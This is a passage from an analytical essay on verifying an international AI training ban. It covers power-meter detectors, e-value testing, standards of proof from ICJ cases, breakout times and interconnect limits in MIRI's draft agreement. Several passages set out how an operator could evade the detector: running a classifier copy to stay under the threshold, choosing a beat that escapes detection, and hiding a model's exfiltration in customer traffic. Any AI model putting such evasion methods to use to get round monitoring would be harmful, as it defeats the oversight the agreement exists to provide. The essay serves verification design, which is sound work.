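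An inspector can therefore check the product after every window without increasing the risk of a false alarm. A second team can also continue where the first stopped. Suppose the first team's product is 40, which is suggestive but below the threshold. Because of that result, a second team watches for another week and obtains 30. Multiplying the two results gives 1,200, which passes the threshold. Ramdas and Wang point out that p-values are difficult to combine in this way, since the second study may have been run only because of what the first one found.

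Sequential testing can also be faster than testing a fixed sample. In an example from Ramdas and Wang, a fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with 5% error rates in both directions. A sequential test needs fewer than 140 on average. At Facility F, a window that scored above all 5,000 innocent windows would have an e-value of about 35, so two such windows at the start of the record would be enough for an alarm.

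However, the product is slow to reach the alarm threshold if a violation starts late. An innocent window typically multiplies the product by about 0.82, so after one innocent day it is near 10⁻²⁴. A run that began on the second day would have to reverse this decline before it could trigger an alarm. That would take about an hour and a half if every window had the highest possible e-value, and much longer if the operator disguised the run. Inspectors could instead start a new test each day and divide the false-alarm allowance among the tests. With 365 tests a year, each product would have to reach 365,000 to trigger an alarm, but four windows with the highest e-value would still be enough.

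Multiplying e-values has a stricter condition, which is that each one must average at most 1 for an innocent site regardless of what happened in earlier windows. Suppose 1 innocent site in 100 runs a job for weeks, and every window of that job scores in the top 1% of innocent windows. The p-values are still correct across all the sites together, but the product of the e-values at that site passes 1,000 within five windows. The false-alarm rate is then at least 1%, ten times the intended 0.1%.

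Ramdas and Wang show that inspectors who don't know how the windows depend on each other can safely average the e-values but not multiply them. But averaging would be useless for this test. No window can have an e-value above about 35, so the average could never reach 1,000.

### Who sets the base rate?

Ville's inequality limits false alarms without a base rate, but the body needs one to calculate the probability that Facility F broke the rules. A product of 1,000 does not mean that the odds of a violation are 1,000 to 1. The body's members would probably disagree about the base rate, and there is no history of inspected sites from which to calculate it. An accuser might assume that 1 site in 10 is in violation, and the host state might assume 1 in 10,000. After an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 870, the accuser would put the probability of a violation at 99%, and the host state would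 put it at 8%.

Whoever sets the base rate could therefore settle a case before anyone looks at the evidence. Drafters could write a single rate into the agreement, which would treat all states alike, but it would be a guess and would go out of date. A technical secretariat could revise the rate as inspections accumulated, but it would then have to decide whether to assign some states a higher rate than others.

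A state's record affects the probability of a violation. A government that has hidden one training run is presumably more likely than average to hide another. But an unresolved past alarm is poor evidence, because the same innocent workload may have caused both it and the new one. Counting both would mistakenly treat correlated tests as independent. States with many data centres would also have more false alarms. A state with 500 sites, each tested daily at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would average one every two days. It would be fairer to count only confirmed violations and compare them with the number of sites inspected. A clean record should also lower the probability somewhat, though a state might comply for years before it had a run it wanted to hide.

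The body could avoid much of this dispute by publishing the likelihood ratio and letting each member choose a base rate. Ramdas and Wang describe a similar difficulty with statistical tests that depend on the analyst's prior beliefs, since such tests may convince only the analyst. With a published ratio of 870, a member who started from a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would arrive at a 47% probability of a violation, and one who started from 1 in 100 would arrive at 90%. They would still disagree about Facility F, but they could see that they disagreed only about the base rate.

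A likelihood ratio also involves judgement, because somebody has to choose the two explanations it compares. The ratio of 870 compares disguised training with ordinary customer inference. The ratio is close to 1 when the alternative is a permitted load with a training-like beat. When there are several possible innocent explanations, Ramdas and colleagues use the lowest score against any of them. By that standard, a meter alarm would prove nothing against Facility F until job logs or other evidence had ruled out a permitted load with that kind of beat.

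This is a good discipline, but a body could not apply it to every possible excuse. An operator can always claim, for example, that it discarded the results of its training. The body would have to decide which innocent explanations were plausible enough to need an answer, and its members' views about base rates would influence that choice.

### An operator who knows the threshold

The calculations so far hold the base rate fixed, but an operator can study the test before deciding whether to cheat. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In a simple version, the operator gains G from a hidden run if it goes undetected and loses L if caught. Cheating is profitable on average only when (1 − d) × G is greater than d × L, where d is the detection rate. At a detection rate of 87%, a penalty of 15% of the gain is enough to deter the operator. At 43%, the lowest rate in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest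 tests, the penalty has to be about a third larger than the gain.

Deterrence also requires inspectors to pursue alarms. Suppose they do so only when a violation is more likely than not. If violations were very rare, inspectors would ignore alarms and cheating would be worthwhile. Violations would then become more common until inspectors pursued every alarm, and a large enough penalty would deter cheating. In this model, violations settle near the rate at which an alarm means a 50% chance of a violation. That rate is about 3% for a test with a likelihood ratio of 32 and about 0.1% for one with a ratio of 870. The better test reduces cheating, but the chance of a violation after an alarm stays near 50%.

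Inspectors can do better by committing in advance to pursue every alarm, for example under a rule that makes the first follow-up automatic. Operators would then have less reason to cheat, and nearly all the alarms would be false. A long series of false alarms could therefore mean that the system was working, or that violators had found a way around the test.

An operator who cheats may try to stay just below the threshold. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, one evader ran a copy of the classifier alongside the hidden job, trained while the copy estimated the probability of training at below 30%, and switched to other work when the estimate rose. Such methods evaded that version of the classifier up to 94% of the time.

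A test that accumulates evidence makes it harder to hide by staying just short of the alarm threshold. Suppose an operator kept every window at a p-value of 0.02, too high to trigger a 1% alarm. Each window would multiply the product by about 3.5, and the product would pass 1,000 after six windows, or half an hour. To stay hidden indefinitely, the operator would have to keep the geometric mean of its p-values at about 0.25 or higher. The mean for an innocent site is about 0.37, so the hidden run would have to look almost like permitted work for as long as it lasted.

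*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* assumes that the operator knows the detector and its threshold, so the published rates do not depend on secrecy. The study tried eight methods of disguise at a total of 46 settings, and the tracker caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of them. The strongest disguise was tested separately over whole days, and its 87% detection rate is an average over runs with different beats. When the beat was between about 0.9 and 1.3 cycles per second, the tracker flagged only 1–7% of windows. An operator who knew this could choose a beat in that range. About 80 of the 200 simulated runs would fall in that range, and if all 26 runs that escaped detection were among them, about a third of the runs in the range escaped.

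This choice would hardly change the chance of a violation after an alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance would be 40% with a detection rate of 67%, compared with 47% at a detection rate of 87%. The choice would matter more when there is no alarm. At a base rate of 10%, a day without an alarm lowers the chance of a violation to 1.4% if the detection rate is 87%, but only to 3.5% if it is 67%. If an operator could reliably reproduce the conditions under which the evidence never builds up, inspectors would learn almost nothing even from months without an alarm.

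## How sure should a body be before it finds a violation?

After an alarm from the facility meter, the chance of a violation at Facility F might be 47%. That could be enough to justify sending more inspectors, but few people would think it enough to justify bombing a data centre. The right standard of proof depends on what the body would do after a finding and how much harm each kind of mistake would cause, so no test result can settle it.

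### Standards used between states

International bodies mostly express their standards in words. The lowest in common use is "reasonable grounds to believe", which fact-finders generally take to mean enough reliable information for an ordinarily prudent person to believe that something happened. The Investigation and Identification Team of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) applies this standard when it identifies who used chemical weapons in Syria. In 2020 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team is not a court, and it leaves it to OPCW member states to decide whether Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention.

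Under a balance of probabilities, a claim succeeds if it is more likely to be true than false. "Clear and convincing" evidence must make the claim much more likely than not. "Fully conclusive" evidence comes close to the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Only the balance of probabilities has an agreed percentage, anything above 50%.

Some judges treat the standard of proof as personal conviction. *Annexe 4* (2015), a legal document on the website of the Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky, quotes a former president of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal as saying that the burden of proof was simply to convince him. A state accused of secret training could hardly predict what such a judge would require.

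### Three judgments of the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, has no single standard of proof. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) describes three standards in the Court's case law. One is the prima facie standard, under which the Court accepts a party's evidence if the other side does not rebut it.

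In *Nicaragua* (1986), the United States refused to take part in the main proceedings. The Court's Statute still required the judges to satisfy themselves that Nicaragua's claims were well founded in fact and law. They took this to require convincing evidence, as far as the nature of the case allowed. They also warned that many reports of an event may come from one source and so prove no more than that source alone. Two alarms at Facility F would raise the same problem if they had the same innocent cause.

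American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* and a mine damaged an American warship. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States argued before the ICJ that the attacks were self-defence. The court placed the burden of proof on the United States and found its evidence on both incidents insufficient.

For the missile, the United States offered satellite pictures of the alleged launch sites, expert reports and a Kuwaiti officer's testimony. The Court found the pictures unclear. The officer gave his statement ten years after the attack and had seen neither the launch nor the impact. The evidence about the mine was stronger, since mine-clearing teams had found other mines nearby with serial numbers matching those on Iranian mines. But Iraq was also laying mines, and the Court called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

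The Court also considered only whether the United States had proved its case against Iran, and declined to decide whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to have fired the missile. Under this approach, an accuser of Facility F could not win merely by showing that secret training explained the meter readings better than a bulk evaluation job did.

The judgment does not specify what level of proof would have been enough. Higgins (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, criticised this omission and called for more transparency in the treatment of evidence. She did see general agreement that "the graver the charge the more confidence must there be in the evidence", as quoted in *Annexe 4*. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* concludes that an implicit standard was developing through *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms*, but that a 2005 judgment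 in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda made the standard unclear again.

In *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), Bosnia argued for proof on a balance of probabilities because the case concerned breaches of a treaty. Serbia replied that such a grave charge required proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. Citing its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence both that genocide had taken place and that Serbia was responsible for it. For the charges that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, it required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". It found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had broken its duties to prevent and punish it.

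MIRI's draft similarly gives a state two duties, not to conduct a prohibited run and not to permit one. A body could require stronger proof to find that a government had trained a model itself than to find that it had failed to stop one of Facility F's customers from doing so.

*Bosnian Genocide* also addresses how a body should use earlier findings made at a lower standard of proof. Bosnia relied partly on interim decisions of the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose judges could issue international arrest warrants on reasonable grounds. The Court gave the interim decisions no weight, but it treated findings made after a full trial as highly persuasive. In one case, the tribunal ruled in 2005 that a genocide charge was strong enough to proceed, then acquitted the defendant of genocide a year later. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, so that a decision to inspect Facility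 F could not later count as evidence that the host state had cheated.

### Weighing the two errors

Decision theory offers a way to choose between these standards. Let p be the probability of a violation, W the cost of wrongly acting against an innocent state, and M the cost of a miss. Acting has an average cost of (1 − p) × W, because it is a mistake only if the state is innocent. Not acting has an average cost of p × M. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to

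p > W / (W + M).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a false finding to the harm from a missed violation. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, the same as a balance of probabilities.

Suppose the body is considering an extra inspection of Facility F. A needless inspection would take up staff time and might expose some commercial secrets, but failing to inspect could let a secret training run continue. If missing a violation would do nine times as much harm as a needless inspection, the threshold for inspecting is a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, probability of a violation. A mistaken armed strike could kill people and start a war. If it would do nine times as much harm as failing to strike when there is a violation, the threshold is 90%.

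The harm from a miss, M, must include only harm that this response would prevent and milder ones would not. If cutting Facility F's power would stop the run just as well as bombing the facility, M for the strike is close to zero, and even certainty about the violation would not justify it. The law of self-defence leads to a similar result because it requires force to be necessary. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ was not satisfied that the US attacks on the platforms had been necessary, and it observed that there was no evidence the United States had complained to Iran about military activity there.

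The probability also has to cover all four elements of the charge, from the training itself to the state's responsibility. If each element is 90% likely and they are independent, the whole charge is only 66% likely. For the whole charge to be 90% likely, each element would need to be about 97% likely.

Together with Bayes' rule, the two thresholds determine how strong the evidence has to be:

| Base rate of violations | Likelihood ratio needed for the inspection (10%) | Likelihood ratio needed for the strike (90%) |
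|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 8,991 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 891 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 81 |

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the facility meter's alarm (ratio 870) would justify an inspection but not a strike, and the chip counters' alarm (ratio 32) would justify neither. At a base rate of 1 in 10, inspectors would need no alarm, and the meter's alarm alone would justify a strike. A high standard of proof therefore gives Facility F little protection if its accuser can choose the base rate.

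### High stakes on both sides

People who favour a low standard point to the harm a missed violation could do. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10%, which they consider unacceptable. They compare the danger of a single superintelligence outside the agreement to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. If a missed violation would do 999 times as much harm as a false finding, the threshold for a finding falls to a 0.1% probability of a violation.

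At that threshold, the body would need almost no evidence. If 1 in 1,000 sites is in violation, an untested site is already at the threshold, and even a slight suspicion would justify acting against it.

People who make this argument also tend to overstate the expected harm of missing a single run. The catastrophe would come from a superintelligence, but the charge is only that a run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set that limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with current algorithms, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms, so a run just above it would probably not be catastrophic. If a superintelligence would do a million units of harm, and a missed run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to one, the expected harm of the miss is ten units. The chance would be higher for a much larger run or after a breakthrough in training methods, which would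 strengthen the case for a low standard.

A wrongful response could be catastrophic too. If a strike on another nuclear power's data centre risked a nuclear war, W would also be enormous. Less severe mistakes could drive states out of the agreement, which would increase the danger the agreement was meant to reduce.

People who favour a high standard can cite Higgins's principle and *Bosnian Genocide*, but the Court was judging events that had ended years earlier. Wrongly rejecting a claim could deny victims a remedy, but it could not allow the original crime to continue. A body that suspects a prohibited training run is under way may still be able to stop it, so missing a violation could do more harm than it would in court.

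Higgins's principle concerns the gravity of the charge, but most of the harm from a mistaken finding comes from the response to it. An accusation of secret training does some damage to a state's reputation by itself, but asking to see Facility F's logs does fairly little harm, however grave the suspicion. The base rate already accounts for the rarity of grave violations, so requiring stronger evidence because they are rare would count rarity twice.

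A better reason for a high standard is that some responses to a finding are irreversible. If the finding proves wrong, a state can lift sanctions and pay compensation, but it cannot undo the deaths from a military strike. Failing to find a real violation may also be irreversible, because nobody can be sure of deleting every copy of a trained model. The case for caution is strongest when the body can still stop the training run by reversible means.

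### Matching the standard to the response

Much of this dispute goes away if each response has its own standard of proof. A 47% chance of a violation could justify sending more inspectors to Facility F, but not sanctions or force. This would allow the early action wanted by people who fear a catastrophe, while addressing fears of false accusations with strong protection against the most harmful responses. Each step could also produce evidence for the next. Inspectors might find an undeclared copy of a model in training, or the customer job that caused the alarm.

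A low standard for inspections still means that inspectors would visit many innocent sites. If every inspected site had exactly a 10% chance of being in violation, nine out of ten would be innocent on average. MIRI's draft lets states request challenge inspections of suspected sites in other states, with a limit of 20 a year in each inspected state. At 10%, 20 inspections would uncover two violations on average, if inspectors recognised every violation. The limit may also raise the standard in practice, since the body would have to save its inspections for the most suspicious sites.

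Separate standards do not settle how harmful each error is. A government that considers superintelligence a remote prospect will consider a missed violation less harmful than MIRI does, and no experiment is likely to resolve the disagreement soon. Negotiators could still agree on the standards without agreeing on the reasons for them.

The problem is harder when the evidence stops improving. Suppose inspectors have done all they can at Facility F, the chance of a violation is 60%, and the only response that would stop the run requires 90%. Further inspection then can't settle the original dispute. A temporary shutdown could justify a lower threshold, because it would stop the run but could be reversed if the operator turned out to be innocent. If a wrongful shutdown did about as much harm as a missed violation, a 50% chance would be enough. But a temporary shutdown requires the host state's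 cooperation, and a state determined to finish the run would probably refuse.

### What "credible" means in the draft agreement

MIRI's draft uses different words for the evidence that different responses require, but neither version defines them. The versions also differ on who decides:

| Decision | Evidence required | Who decides in the first version | Who decides in the revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
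| Challenge inspection | "Credible information" | Majority of the Executive Council | Consensus of the Executive Council |
| Finding of a violation | No standard stated | Majority of the Executive Council | Consensus of the Executive Council |
| Protective action, including force | "Credible evidence" | Any member state | Any member state |

In the version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, the Executive Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In the revised version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China.

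The change from "information" to "evidence" suggests a somewhat higher standard for protective actions. But "credible" seems to mean something fairly weak elsewhere in the draft. Article X protects whistleblowers who provide "credible information" in good faith. That protection would be of little use if they first had to prove their claims, so the phrase presumably covers any report believable enough to investigate. If "credible" means the same in Article XII, which covers protective actions, a state could attack Facility F on evidence that, under the cost-ratio rule, would justify only an inspection.

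Article XII requires credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence. But the draft assumes that aim whenever unauthorised development breaks the training limits, so credible evidence of a large enough run would cover both the breach and the aim.

The article also requires protective actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. States should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". These conditions restrict the choice of response but do not specify how sure a state must be that the violation is real. For example, a precise airstrike on Facility F could be proportionate to the suspected run even if the operator were innocent.

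The commentary by Scher and colleagues does not discuss how strong the evidence for protective actions should be either. It explains that the draft describes these actions openly to strengthen deterrence and discourage misuse. Its precedents include the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025.

The lack of a standard for finding violations matters because the Executive Council can respond to a finding by calling for sanctions, requiring a state to give up AI hardware or recommending protective actions. A voting rule can't replace a standard, because in the first version eight of the 15 members could find a violation even if those eight thought one only slightly more likely than not and the other seven were sure the state was innocent. Members could also apply different standards without saying so.

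The revised version has a different weakness, because it requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the Executive Council, which presumably include findings of violation. The United States or China could then block a finding against itself, however strong the evidence. Either could also veto a challenge inspection on its own territory. That veto matters less for Facility F, which is registered and already open to monitoring, than for a suspected secret site. Yet either country could take protective action against the other, including a strike, without the Council's approval.

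The Executive Council reviews protective actions afterwards, but in the revised version, the United States or China could presumably veto a ruling against its own action. A state outside the agreement would not be bound by Article XII. If that state sued an attacker at the ICJ and the Court had jurisdiction, the attacker would probably have to meet the standard in *Oil Platforms*, where even "highly suggestive" evidence was not enough.

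Drafters could fix much of this by naming a standard for each response. They could require reasonable grounds for an inspection, a balance of probabilities for a temporary shutdown, clear and convincing evidence for sanctions, and fully conclusive evidence for force. They could also place the burden of proof on any state that uses force. Critics would likely object that conclusive proof might come only after the training run had finished. Scher and colleagues set deadlines of hours and days for resolving disputes, in the hope that states will wait for a ruling before they act.

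## How does the speed of a training run limit the time for proof?

A body can meet a high standard of proof only if it has time to collect the evidence. Arms-control specialists call the available time "breakout time". It runs from the start of a violation until other states can no longer stop the violator from benefiting from it. For a nuclear programme, analysts usually count the time until the state has enough material for one bomb.

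### Nuclear timetables

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, plans its inspections around two estimates. The significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* puts it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn its material into metal parts for a weapon. This second estimate assumes that the state already has the factories, has tested the processes and has built the rest of the device.

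In the glossary's 2001 edition, the IAEA wrote that inspectors should normally detect a diversion within roughly the conversion time. It also set timeliness goals, which determine how often they inspect:

| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
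| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The detection goals are not always strict enough. A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the weapon parts weeks before inspectors were due to detect the diversion.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to lengthen the breakout time itself. The Obama administration said the deal would keep Iran at least a year away from enough material for one bomb. The text, in the UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* (2016), limited Iran to 5,060 enrichment centrifuges for ten years and to a stockpile of 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to no more than 3.67%, for 15 years. That stockpile would contain about 7 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium.

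### How long a run takes

In an AI agreement, the FLOP limit takes the place of the significant quantity, and chips take the place of centrifuges. Suppose each H100 achieves 40% of its peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then needs about 29,200 chip-days, and dividing by the number of chips gives its duration:

| Limit | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips (Facility F) | 100,000 chips |
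|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (must report) | 18 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | 6 months | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (pre-training ban) | 5 years | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 years | 8 years | 292 days | 29 days |

Facility F could therefore exceed MIRI's main limit in under three days. The estimate depends on the chips' efficiency. Scher and colleagues assume an 8-bit number format and half of peak speed, which would cut the time to 28 hours. Disguising the run could lengthen it, perhaps to nearly six days.

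Raising the limit to 10²⁶ FLOP would give inspectors 292 days before Facility F broke the rule, but it would also legalise every smaller run. With a low limit, the operator breaks the rule sooner, but inspectors may have more time between the breach and the point at which the model becomes dangerous. If the model became dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would have about 289 days after Facility F passed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

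Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and better algorithms would reduce the amount. If they cut it by a factor of 3 in a year, Facility F would reach the same capability in 97 days. It would take five days if they cut it by a factor of 60, the highest published estimate of progress.

The reporting rule gives inspectors more time to act during the run. An unreported run at Facility F breaks that rule after 42 minutes, about 69 hours before it exceeds the limit set by the outright ban. Inspectors who could quickly prove the failure to report would not have to wait for the run to exceed that limit.

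### Deadlines longer than the run

The version of MIRI's draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website requires an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and to explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the inspecting agency's call, but the Executive Council must approve the inspection first, and its vote has no deadline.

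The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. Under the Iran deal, the IAEA first asked for an explanation, with no deadline. If it then requested access to an undeclared site, the two sides had 14 days to agree on arrangements. A joint commission had seven more days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to do it. These periods add up to 24 days, which start with the request for access, as the Wisconsin Project's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* explains.

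The table compares these periods with a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, on the generous assumption that the accuser complains the moment the run starts.

| Procedure | Time allowed | FLOP at Facility F by then | Largest site where the run would last that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft: acknowledgement | 36 hours | 5 × 10²³ | 19,500 chips |
| Draft: explanation | 5 days | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5,800 chips |
| Draft: explanation, then access | 6 days | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 4,900 chips |
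| Chemical Weapons Convention: clarification | 10 days | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 2,900 chips |
| Iran deal: access | 24 days | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 chips |

In practice, the complaint would come later. Suppose the meter at Facility F raised an alarm after six hours and the accuser complained at once. Even if the host state met every deadline, the run would end 56 hours before the explanation was due.

Critics thought the Iranian timetable was too slow even for uranium. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections*, experts from both American parties had wanted inspectors to have access "anytime/anywhere". Yet the timetable was stricter than the IAEA's usual access rules, which set no deadline for settling a dispute over access. A separate procedure for disputes under the deal could take 35 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)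 at a Glance*. These periods are short compared with a breakout time of a year, but a three-day training run would finish well before either had passed.

Shortening the explanation period to 24 hours would help at Facility F, although the operator would have little time to collect accurate records. The missing deadline for the Council's vote is easier to fix. The same draft allows only 24 hours for consensus on technical changes before the Council must vote, and drafters could apply that rule to inspections.

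### Why late proof is worth less

If a state diverts 25 kg of uranium-235, others might still find and seize the physical material. A finished AI model, however, is a file, and an operator could copy a full terabyte in less than six minutes over a link of 25 gigabits per second. If inspectors proved the violation the next day and seized every chip at Facility F, the violator could still have a copy of the model.

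In their draft agreement for MIRI, Scher and colleagues accept this problem for existing models. They write that it is not feasible to stop people from using models with openly released parameters, so the draft restricts large modifications instead.

An operator whose run is stopped early still keeps some of the benefit. Developers save copies of the model during training, so an operator interrupted at 80% could continue from the last copy elsewhere. The remaining fifth of a 10²⁴ FLOP run would take 1,000 chips about six days.

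Proof that comes after a training run still has some value. The prospect of later sanctions can deter a state, and a finding can justify closer monitoring to prevent a larger run. Serving a large model to many users also takes many chips, which inspectors may be watching. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest keeping a model's parameters inside one secure data centre and monitoring that site closely. But this works only if the security is in place before anyone copies the parameters.

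### Responding sooner

Inspectors can gain time by acting on weaker evidence while the investigation continues. Under the cost-ratio rule, a reversible measure needs less certainty than a permanent one. MIRI's draft lets the inspecting agency limit the speed of the chips as well as shut them down completely. If inspectors slowed Facility F's chips to a tenth of their normal speed one day into a run, the remaining 46 hours of work would take 19 days, which is long enough for the draft's explanation and access periods if the Council votes quickly.

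An innocent operator would meanwhile lose nine tenths of its capacity. In the earlier example of a state with 500 sites and a false alarm every two days, six days of restrictions after each alarm would keep about three innocent sites restricted at any time. Drafters could reduce the harm by compensating operators and making the restrictions expire automatically. The draft already contains a model for automatic expiry. It lets the agency's director-general change the FLOP limits immediately in an emergency but cancels the change after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

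Continuous monitoring removes the wait for access. The Iran deal provided for electronic seals, real-time enrichment monitors, and daily access to the Natanz enrichment site on request. MIRI's draft similarly requires continuous on-site verification at registered data centres, so inspectors at Facility F would not need to call a challenge inspection to enter. They would still need time to interpret the evidence, and somebody would have to decide how to respond.

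Operators doing permitted work would have foreign inspectors permanently near their customers' data and commercial secrets. Scher and colleagues expect that military and intelligence agencies may refuse any monitoring of their own data centres. They suggest less intrusive methods for sensitive sites but warn that unequal treatment could make the agreement seem unfair. They also think that chips secure enough for inspectors to monitor remotely will probably take two to five years to develop. They expect that, until then, operators will have to accept inspectors on site or switch the chips off.

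Scher and colleagues argue that consolidation, which means moving chips into a few declared sites, limits the danger of breakout because other states can more easily watch the chips and disable them if necessary. But consolidation can also make a run faster. A site with 1,000 chips would take 29 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP on its own. Moving the chips from ten such sites into one well-connected building cuts this to 2.9 days. The difference is smaller in practice, since separate sites can train a model together over the internet, though less efficiently.

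Consolidation therefore helps only if inspectors can respond before the chips finish a training run. It would also force owners of small clusters to move their hardware and use it remotely, which Scher and colleagues do not consider a heavy burden because cloud customers already work this way. Their revised draft also lets the Executive Council limit annual chip production, so that states cannot shorten their breakout time by stockpiling chips. Destroying existing chips would lengthen breakout time further, but Scher and colleagues doubt the extra time would be worth the loss of useful AI services.

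### Slowing the run

Interconnect limits restrict how fast chips can exchange data. In a large training run, many copies of the model process different data and must combine their updates after each step. Copies that answer customers' questions do not need to communicate with one another. Scher and Thiergart propose fast links within groups of, for example, 128 chips and very slow links between the groups.

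Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea of limiting traffic between machines, using two machines with two A100 chips each. Training sent 2–3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while answering questions in text sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation reached about 700 kilobytes per second, so they proposed a limit of one megabyte per second. They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which each machine works alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still far above the limit.

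An alarm at that level would reveal a run without slowing it down. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a reasonable hard cap could make large runs about 100 times slower. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP at Facility F would then take 292 days, which would give inspectors time for all the procedures in the table, including the Iran deal's 24-day procedure.

However, the cap would not prevent training within a group. A group of 128 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 228 days, or reach the draft's limit for post-training in 23 days. Reinforcement learning may also need less communication because much of it consists of generating answers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not settle whether limits would stop it, and they warn that better methods of distributed training could work within the cap. Their prototype also ran on software that a dishonest operator could easily falsify, so a real agreement would need a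 physical limit that inspectors could check.

A cap on link speed would also hinder permitted work. Loading a one-terabyte model at one megabyte per second takes nearly 12 days, and Facility F's customers use many models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest exceptions for loading, perhaps through a server where inspectors first check the model. They also estimate that 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, could need about 1.4 megabytes per second to serve customers, which is more than the cap from their small experiment would allow. They did not test other permitted uses of AI chips, such as weather simulation.

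Capping the bandwidth of the site's outside connection could slow the theft of a finished model, and Anthropic already uses such limits for security. But at the same rate of use per chip, Facility F's customer traffic could reach 200 megabytes per second. An operator who hid a one-terabyte model in that much traffic could send it out in less than an hour and a half.

### The cost of haste

All measures that depend on a quick response risk more mistakes. The facility meter detected fewer than half of the best-disguised simulated runs in their first hour, so a body that had to decide within an hour would either miss many violations or have to lower the alarm threshold and restrict more innocent sites. When the IAEA checks nuclear material accounts, it usually sets the probability of a false alarm at 5% or less to limit the number of false anomalies that inspectors must investigate.

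Short deadlines can also create misleading evidence. An operator with 36 hours to collect records for 10,000 chips might omit a job or misstate when it ran, and inspectors could mistake the error for concealment. A hostile accuser could exploit this by making complaints whenever a rival was busy.

These are good reasons not to rush a finding of noncompliance, but they are weaker objections to a brief restriction. Inspectors could slow Facility F's chips within hours and give the host state weeks to explain the alarm, as long as the restriction did not count as evidence of guilt. Losing capacity for weeks would still penalize an innocent operator, so a milder restriction with a longer investigation might be better than a shutdown.

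This compromise is harder to apply at a site with 100,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, before a council had time to meet. Inspectors could make an alarm slow the chips automatically, but the detector's false-alarm rate is untested, and a false alarm would disrupt a very large business. Interconnect limits would not depend on the detector, but operators would have to accept them before anyone suspected a violation.

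## When should a state have to explain itself?

If the meter at Facility F raises an alarm, the operator holds most of the records that could explain it, including job logs, customer orders and maintenance reports. An agreement can make the host state share that information in three ways. A duty to declare requires regular reports before anyone suspects a violation. A duty to explain requires an answer about a particular anomaly, meaning an observation that does not fit the declaration. Shifting the burden of proof goes further, because the state then loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

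Suppose the meter records a training-like beat for a week, and after an investigation, secret training and a customer's batch job seem equally likely.

| Rule | What the host state must do | Result if the evidence stays even |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to declare | Report the week's workloads | No finding of training, but a missing or false report is a separate breach |
| Duty to explain | Answer questions about the beat and supply the logs | No finding of training, but a failure to answer is a separate breach |
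| Shifted burden of proof | Show that the work was permitted | Finding of training |

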